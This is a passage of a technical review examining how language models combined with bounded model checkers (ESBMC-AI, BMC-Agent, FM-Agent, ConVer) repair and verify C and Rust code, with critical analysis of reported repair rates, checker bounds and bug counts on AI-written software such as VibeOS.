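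The sample doesn't reflect how common each type of error is, but weighting each type's repair rate by its frequency among the 50,000 programs makes little difference and gives an average of about 77%. The eight types cover about 70% of all violations, and the paper gives no repair rates for the rest, including more than 5,000 invalid pointers. Dantas and colleagues cite an 80% success rate for buffer overflows and pointer errors "across a corpus of 50 000 C programs", but the published counts cover only the 1,337.

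GPT-4o was released in May 2024 and is now several generations old. Current models would probably repair more of these programs on the first attempt. They might also depend less on ESBMC, so it is harder to predict how much its counterexamples would help them.

### How much the counterexample helps

Tihanyi and colleagues write that models fix 80–90% of the errors when given the counterexample and stack trace, but only about 31–37% without them. This comparison is central to the case for ESBMC-AI, but it appears in a single sentence of the paper, without a table, a sample size or the name of the model. The 80–90% range also doesn't match the overall repair rate of 78%.

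The wording of the prompt may explain part of the gap. The release notes for ESBMC-AI 0.4.0, *Exciting News for Software Developers*, report a rise from 35% to 90% in initial tests and attribute it to prompts tailored to the type of error. According to the paper, a general request to fix the code based on the counterexample would work much less well. The paper doesn't specify whether the models without ESBMC's output still received the tailored instructions.

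One example does show how a counterexample can help. A function named `MD5`, which does not implement the MD5 hash algorithm, multiplies 402,654,240 by 9 and overflows. In ten attempts without ESBMC's output, the model flagged MD5 as insecure and pointed out an unused password string, but never found the overflow. When given the counterexample, it fixed the line that overflows.

Models can find many errors unaided when asked to look for them. Blain and Noiseux returned 89 flagged programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised the vulnerability in 70 of them, including 12 of the 18 written by GPT-4o. Recognising an error is easier than repairing it, and these were different programs, but the result suggests that the baseline of 31–37% depends heavily on what the models are asked to do.

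Charalambous and colleagues used neural network code to compare prompts with and without ESBMC's output more systematically. They produced 81,129 variants of 505 NeuroCodeBench programs using Mull, a tool that makes small changes such as replacing `<` with `<=`. They removed the assertions about the networks' outputs and checked only memory safety. ESBMC performed much better on these checks than on the arithmetic properties, but still left many programs undecided after 300 seconds. The paper shows ESBMC's verdicts for 25,952 variants.

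The repair experiments were far smaller, using 100 of the variants and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model than GPT-4o, with 144 different prompts. Many programs were too long for the model's input limit, so the prompts contained either a section of code around the error or only the faulty line. Patches generated from a section almost never compiled, often because the model left out large parts of the code. About half of the patches compiled when the prompt contained only the faulty line.

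For the single-line prompts, the average share of patches that passed ESBMC's check was 5.3% without ESBMC's output. It was 7.1% with the output after the code and 9.6% with the output before it. The text concludes that feedback from ESBMC made the results worse, but this holds only for the share that compiled, which fell from 55% to about 41%. The best prompt repaired about 18% of the programs, and repeated attempts raised this to about 25%, with little gain after the third. (The prompts also assigned the model a role. "Dog" worked about as well as "automated code repair tool".)

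ESBMC's output helped somewhat in this study, but the improvement was far smaller than the one Tihanyi and colleagues report, from about a third to 80–90%. A weaker model that sees one line of unfamiliar code may be unable to use the information. How much a capable model benefits is poorly documented.

### What a passing repair establishes

ESBMC-AI treats a program as repaired when ESBMC reports success, so what counts as repaired depends on ESBMC's settings. Tihanyi and colleagues list a bound of 1, unwinding assertions turned off and a time limit of 10 seconds. With these settings, ESBMC checks at most one iteration of each loop, so it would report success on the earlier example, where a loop writes five values into a four-element array.

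The paper gives no separate settings for judging the patches, so the same ones probably applied. ESBMC failed to reach a verdict on only 4% of the patched programs, which fits this reading. Mahmud and colleagues, who used a bound of 10 and a 60-second limit, found that it timed out on 34% of theirs. Their programs were in C++, which is harder for ESBMC than C, so the comparison is only suggestive.

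If the patches did get only this shallow check, ESBMC searched much less deeply when it approved the repairs than when it labelled the original programs. An error in the third iteration of a loop could put a program on the vulnerable list but lie beyond the depth of the later check, so the program could pass without any repair. Even if all the sampled errors occurred in the first iteration, a patch could move an error to a later one or leave a second error there. The paper doesn't report how often either happened.

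Mahmud and colleagues give some idea of the risk, although they didn't study repairs. In their tests, ESBMC reached a verdict on 219 of the programs in which the sanitizers had caught an error, and it passed 99 of them. One of these programs repeatedly subtracts a divisor from a number and counts the steps in an `int`. For some test inputs, the loop runs more than 2³¹ times and the counter overflows, but ESBMC examined only ten iterations. (The bound may not explain all 99 cases, since the division-by-zero check was also off.)

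Tihanyi and colleagues chose the 10-second limit so that ESBMC-AI could give near-immediate feedback in a code editor or an automated build. They note that ESBMC solved more reachability tasks within 10 seconds than any other tool at SV-COMP 2024. When Mahmud and colleagues doubled both the bound and the time limit, ESBMC found 832 violations instead of 1,103 and reached a verdict on a smaller share of programs, so a larger bound is not always better when time is short.

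This is a good reason to keep the check inside the repair loop short, but a longer check could still follow at the end. Repeating the 500-second search on all 1,044 successful repairs would take at most 145 hours of processor time, or less than an hour if the runs can proceed in parallel on the machine with 192 virtual processors used to label the programs. This would have made the repair rate much more convincing.

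Even a deeper search would not show that the repaired program works as intended. A model can remove an overflow by deleting the calculation, and an empty program passes every check. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that a pass guarantees only that the checked property no longer fails within the bound. No general algorithm can decide whether two programs behave the same, so Tihanyi and colleagues relied on human review. They report in the published paper that at least three experts checked each patch, but in the preprint, which has the same sample and results, they report at least one.

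For the `scanf` errors, the reviewers found that all 160 patches that had passed were correct and preserved the program's behaviour. For the other error types, the paper marks the patches as human-verified but doesn't describe what the reviewers found. Its success counts are the numbers of programs that passed ESBMC, so the review apparently led to no rejections. Having no rejections among more than a thousand patches would be remarkably good, and would be easier to believe if the paper described how the reviewers tested behaviour.

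The second safeguard is to compare the program's size and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program, before and after the repair. An added `if` statement raises the complexity by 1, and for `fscanf` errors the average rose from 4.61 to 5.62, about what a simple added check would produce. A large drop could mean that the model had deleted part of the program. But a patch that replaces a plus with a minus changes neither measure. To catch such a change automatically, ESBMC would need a specification of what each program should do. In later systems such as BMC-Agent, language models also write these specifications.

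## BMC-Agent: checking an AI-generated operating system

The programs in FormAI are short enough for ESBMC to check whole, but an operating system is too large to encode in one formula, since every function call adds code and every loop multiplies it. Functions can be checked one at a time, but a function that is safe in its program may then fail on inputs that no caller ever passes. Checking a function alone therefore requires a contract, which consists of a precondition that its inputs must satisfy and a postcondition that must hold when it returns. Most programs come without contracts, and developers who had a model write their code often don't know the code well enough to supply them.

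Researchers first tried language models on a smaller version of this problem, finding the loop invariants that k-induction often needs. The model proposes an invariant and a solver checks it, so a wrong proposal wastes time but can't produce a false proof. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025) describes a method that then replaces the loop with the proven invariant, so the checker doesn't have to unroll it. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) found that models generated valid invariants in at most 78% of cases and repaired wrong ones in at most 16%. *Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023) had the model suggest the intermediate steps of a whole proof. According to Dantas and colleagues, of 47 hard tasks, Lemur solved 25 and ESBMC by itself solved one.

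These methods still need someone to state the property. In BMC-Agent, language models also write the contracts. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first described the system in May and was later revised. BMC-Agent runs an existing checker, usually CBMC for C and Kani for Rust, and uses language models for the work around it, on the principle "agents propose, solvers verify". The paper's co-authors include Cordeiro, ESBMC's lead developer, and Kroening, who developed CBMC. Dantas and colleagues, including Cordeiro, claim an earlier industrial use of the idea, based on ESBMC code that Cordeiro added to NVIDIA's OpenSMA project in late April 2026.

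### How BMC-Agent arrives at a contract

Sun and colleagues illustrate the process with `read_u32`, a helper function adapted from the operating system VibeOS that assembles a 32-bit number from four bytes. They wrote the surrounding packet parser for the example. In outline:

```c
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {
    return p[0] | p[1] << 8 | p[2] << 16 | (uint32_t)p[3] << 24;
}

uint32_t decode_header(const uint8_t *packet, size_t size) {
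    if (size < 8) return 0;
    uint32_t count = read_u32(packet + 4);
    if (8 + (uint64_t)count * 4 > size) return 0;
    /* reads count numbers, starting at packet + 8, and returns their sum */
}
```

`read_u32` doesn't check that the four bytes exist. Whether this is a bug depends on the callers.

The model first proposes the precondition that `p` is not null. CBMC checks the function under this assumption and returns a counterexample in which `p` is not null but points to fewer than four readable bytes, so `p[3]` is out of bounds. BMC-Agent then checks whether any caller can pass such a pointer.

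In this program, none can. `decode_header` rejects packets shorter than eight bytes before it reads the count from bytes 4 to 7. It then compares the count with the length of the packet. In a packet of 20 bytes, a count of 3 is acceptable because the last number occupies bytes 16 to 19, while a count of 4 makes the function return. (The conversion to 64 bits is essential. In 32-bit arithmetic, a count of 2³⁰ multiplied by 4 would wrap around to 0 and pass the comparison.)

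The counterexample therefore comes from a missing condition in the contract, not a defect in this program. The model tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes at `p`. CBMC checks the function again and finds no violation.

A model given only the function's code could mistake a bug for intended behaviour and write it into the contract. BMC-Agent's model therefore also reads a limited number of the places where the program calls the function. It examines which arguments the callers pass, what they check beforehand and how they use the result, and it prioritises conditions that the calls support.

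### Replacing functions with their contracts

Once `read_u32` has a contract, CBMC can check `decode_header` without analyzing the helper's code. BMC-Agent replaces the helper with a stub, which may return any value that satisfies the postcondition. The caller must establish the precondition, here that four bytes are readable at the given address. `decode_header` is safe even if the stub can return any 32-bit number as the count, because it compares the count with the length before using it. The size of each formula depends mainly on one function instead of the whole program, and BMC-Agent can check independent functions in parallel.

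A stub whose postcondition is too weak causes false alarms. If a function always returns a valid pointer but its contract omits this, the stub can return an invalid one. To limit the problem, BMC-Agent keeps the real code of small functions that are local to a file and contain no loops, recursion or memory allocation. The model can also choose to keep the real code of other functions that a contract would describe too loosely.

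For each function, the model also chooses the loop bounds and which optional checks to run. In the first version of the study, one of these checks exposed an error in a Realtek network driver. CBMC doesn't check for unsigned overflow by default, because C defines the result. With that check on, CBMC found that a calculation in the driver's bounds check could wrap around, so a process with network-administrator rights could read and write device memory at arbitrary offsets.

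### Which counterexamples are bugs

Most counterexamples that CBMC finds this way are not bugs. In one file of the XML library libxml2, the first version of BMC-Agent started with 127 counterexamples and confirmed none. The revised version validates each counterexample in four stages.

BMC-Agent first puts the real callees back, fixes the inputs to those in the counterexample, and runs the checker again. This removes errors that depend on a stub returning an impossible value. It then works upwards through the callers, using the solver to check whether each one can pass the relevant values. Because it checks each call separately, it can find a complete chain of calls that no single execution can follow. For example, two calls in the chain might require opposite values of the same setting.

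In the third stage, a model writes a small program that passes the inputs down from the highest available caller, and BMC-Agent runs it to see whether it crashes. Finally, BMC-Agent uses fixed rules to reject known kinds of false alarm, and a model judges whether each remaining case could occur in practice.

A crash doesn't always confirm the reported bug, because the model also writes the program that crashes. The first version of the paper describes an overflow in `calloc`, VibeOS's function for allocating an array and setting it to zero. The function multiplies the number of elements by their size without checking for overflow. The bug is real, and the project's issue tracker already contained an independent report of it. But the counterexample that BMC-Agent replayed requested 2⁶³ elements of size 0. The product is 0, so nothing overflows. According to Sun and colleagues, the test program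 crashed when it tried to use the result as an array of 2⁶³ elements. BMC-Agent still counted this crash as confirmation of the overflow.

### Results on VibeOS

The VibeOS kernel is about 15,000 lines of C. The system's creator reports in *VibeOS, an aarch64 Operating System built completely in Claude Code* building it in about a month without personally writing any code. VibeOS runs on a small Raspberry Pi and includes a web browser, a C compiler and the game Doom.

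In the revised study, BMC-Agent checked 600 functions of VibeOS and reported 43 candidate bugs, and a review confirmed 21 of them. Nobody knows how many bugs the system contains, so these counts don't show what share BMC-Agent found. Sun and colleagues estimate the cost at $0.15 per function, or about $90 in total.

The first version of the paper claimed 34 confirmed bugs in 675 functions, but this count relied mostly on BMC-Agent's own validation. Sixteen of the 34 were in stb_truetype, an existing open-source font library that VibeOS includes, so they provide little evidence about AI-generated code. Several others were crashes that occur when a caller passes a null pointer. One of these was in `net_get_mac`, which copies the computer's six-byte network address into a buffer that the caller supplies. Nothing in VibeOS calls this function, so BMC-Agent treated it as an entry point that could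 receive any argument. It therefore counted the crash on a null buffer as a bug, a standard by which the C library's `memcpy` is also faulty.

Few of these errors matter for security, because VibeOS has no memory protection and any program can do anything. A missing pointer check in the kernel can crash the machine, but it gives a malicious program no access it didn't already have. The errors in the font library may be more serious, since someone could trigger them with a malformed font file without first running a program.

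Sun and colleagues also ran a rival system, FM-Agent (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026), on VibeOS. Like BMC-Agent, it infers contracts, but it writes them in ordinary language. A language model, rather than a solver, works through each function block by block and judges whether it meets its contract. FM-Agent therefore can't guarantee that a function is free of errors, even within a bound, and its developers don't claim that it can.

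FM-Agent reported 120 candidate bugs in VibeOS, and 20 were confirmed. It found almost the same number of real bugs as BMC-Agent, but reviewers had to read nearly three times as many reports. FM-Agent's confirmed bugs included operations in the wrong order, which BMC-Agent missed. Such errors don't always cause an invalid memory access or an overflow, so CBMC's built-in checks can miss them.

The same is true of some bugs that Ding and colleagues found in their own run on VibeOS. For example, the function `net_ping` always fails immediately if the timeout is under 10 milliseconds, because integer division rounds the number of loop iterations down to 0. A solver would find this error only if the contract stated how a ping should behave.

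### Claude's C Compiler

The difference between the two systems is larger on Claude's C Compiler, which Anthropic had Claude Code write in Rust. The first version of BMC-Agent reported 25 bugs there, and the revised paper reports seven defects. Of the original 25, 24 were in public helper functions that did arithmetic on a position or accessed data there without checking that the position was valid. All the existing callers passed valid positions, so no current path through the compiler triggered an error. Sun and colleagues counted these 24 as bugs under a security setting that lets an attacker call public functions directly, and as latent under their other settings.

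The remaining bug was in `align_up`, which rounds one number up to a multiple of another. If the result is too large to represent, the function returns the original number. For example, rounding the largest 64-bit number up to a multiple of 8 returns a number that leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8. The program doesn't crash, so only a contract that requires the result to be a multiple of the second number can expose the error.

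In the first version of their paper, Sun and colleagues wrote that they had observed no logic errors in the main parts of the compiler. A month earlier, Ding and colleagues had reported 339 bugs in the compiler, including 111 that made it generate incorrect code. BMC-Agent's clean results for those parts were evidently due more to the properties it checked than to the compiler's quality.

In one of these 339 bugs, the compiler fails to recognise `nullptr` because a function that recognises keywords first rejects every word that doesn't begin with one of 16 characters. When a model wrote the contract from this function alone, it included the restriction as a requirement. When it also used the callers' expectations, it required the function to recognise all reserved keywords, and FM-Agent found the error. Without the caller-based contracts and the step-by-step reasoning, FM-Agent found only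 57 bugs in the compiler.

A compiler also suits FM-Agent especially well. To confirm a suspected error, FM-Agent can compile a test program with both Claude's compiler and the established compiler GCC and compare the outputs. A new operating system has no such reference, so FM-Agent has to compare the outcome with the contract that a model inferred.

### What orchestration adds to the same checker

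To measure what BMC-Agent contributes, Sun and colleagues ran the same checkers with and without it. On 29 tasks from Linux drivers, CBMC alone succeeded on 10, and CBMC with BMC-Agent succeeded on 18. ESBMC rose from 10 to 15, so the gain doesn't depend on a single checker, though 29 tasks are too few to show which checker benefits more. On 27 small verification tasks, BMC-Agent didn't help CBMC. This is plausible, because a small program with a stated property has neither of the two obstacles that BMC-Agent is meant to overcome.

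The best independent evidence comes from the Linux kernel maintainers, who by 23 November 2026 had merged 14 of the 42 fixes proposed based on BMC-Agent's findings. A merged fix means that people with no stake in the tool considered the change worthwhile, though the error may not have been exploitable. Errors are also harder to find in Linux drivers than in VibeOS, because the drivers are much more heavily used and reviewed.

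### What a clean result covers

When CBMC finds no violation in a function, BMC-Agent records the function as "verified clean". This result holds only within the chosen bounds and under the inferred contracts, and both limits are easy to overlook.

In the first version, the default bound was four iterations per loop. When an unwinding assertion failed, BMC-Agent treated the failure as a false alarm and tightened the precondition to exclude the longer executions. In `calloc`, a loop sets each allocated byte to zero, so the tightened precondition restricts the check to allocations of a few bytes. A clean result would then look like a full proof to anyone who didn't read the contract. The revised version lets the model choose bounds for each function, but it can still miss errors beyond the chosen bound.

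Bounds also make the results for separate functions less reliable when combined. A stub assumes that the callee's postcondition holds for every permitted input, even if CBMC checked the callee for only a few loop iterations. An error in a later iteration could break the postcondition and make a caller unsafe, even though both functions passed their checks. Passing every function separately therefore gives less assurance than passing a single check of the whole program to the same depth.

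The contracts can be wrong, and some mistakes show up as false alarms. For Claude's C Compiler, for example, the model wrote contracts that incorrectly described how the code stores extended-precision numbers. Kani reported four violations of these contracts, and the final validation stage rejected all four.

A contract that demands too little is harder to notice, because the check passes. Sun and colleagues call this the main way their system misses bugs, and the system cannot detect the problem itself. At one point, a clause that mixed code with prose could end up as a comment in the generated test program, which left CBMC with nothing to check. They added a mode that accepts only C expressions and, in the revised version, a rule that treats a success with no checked conditions as inconclusive.

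A precondition that is too strong hides real errors by excluding the inputs that cause them. Suppose `decode_header` didn't reject short packets. A five-byte packet could then reach `read_u32` with only one readable byte, and the counterexample would reveal a real bug. If the model added a precondition requiring four readable bytes, `read_u32` would pass even though the bug remained.

The revised BMC-Agent has a guard against this. The guard accepts a stronger precondition only if every input that the observed callers can supply satisfies it. In the modified example, the five-byte packet violates the new precondition, so the guard rejects the change and returns the refutation to the model. If the guard accepts a change, BMC-Agent checks that the new precondition holds at each call. However, the guard doesn't guarantee non-deletion, the condition that a revision must not remove genuine errors,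 so a refinement that passes could still hide a bug.

The guard also can't check callers outside the program. The packet parser is safe only if its buffer contains as many bytes as the caller specifies. C gives the parser no way to test this, so the condition remains an assumption. If external code overstates the length, the parser can read past the end of the buffer even though verification found no errors.

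*ConVer* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Cordeiro's group, avoids part of this risk by having the user state a property of the whole program. A model derives the function contracts from that property, and ESBMC then checks that the property follows from the contracts and that each function satisfies its own contract. If both checks pass, the user doesn't have to trust the model's judgement about what the program should do. A bad contract should make the proof fail rather than lead to a false proof.

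So far, ConVer has worked mainly on small programs. With three different models, it verified 82–96% of 45 simple C programs, but only two or three of six programs from a parser for X.509 security certificates. It also requires someone to write down a property in advance. An operating system such as VibeOS would need a large number of properties, and its creator, by their own account, doesn't know systems development.
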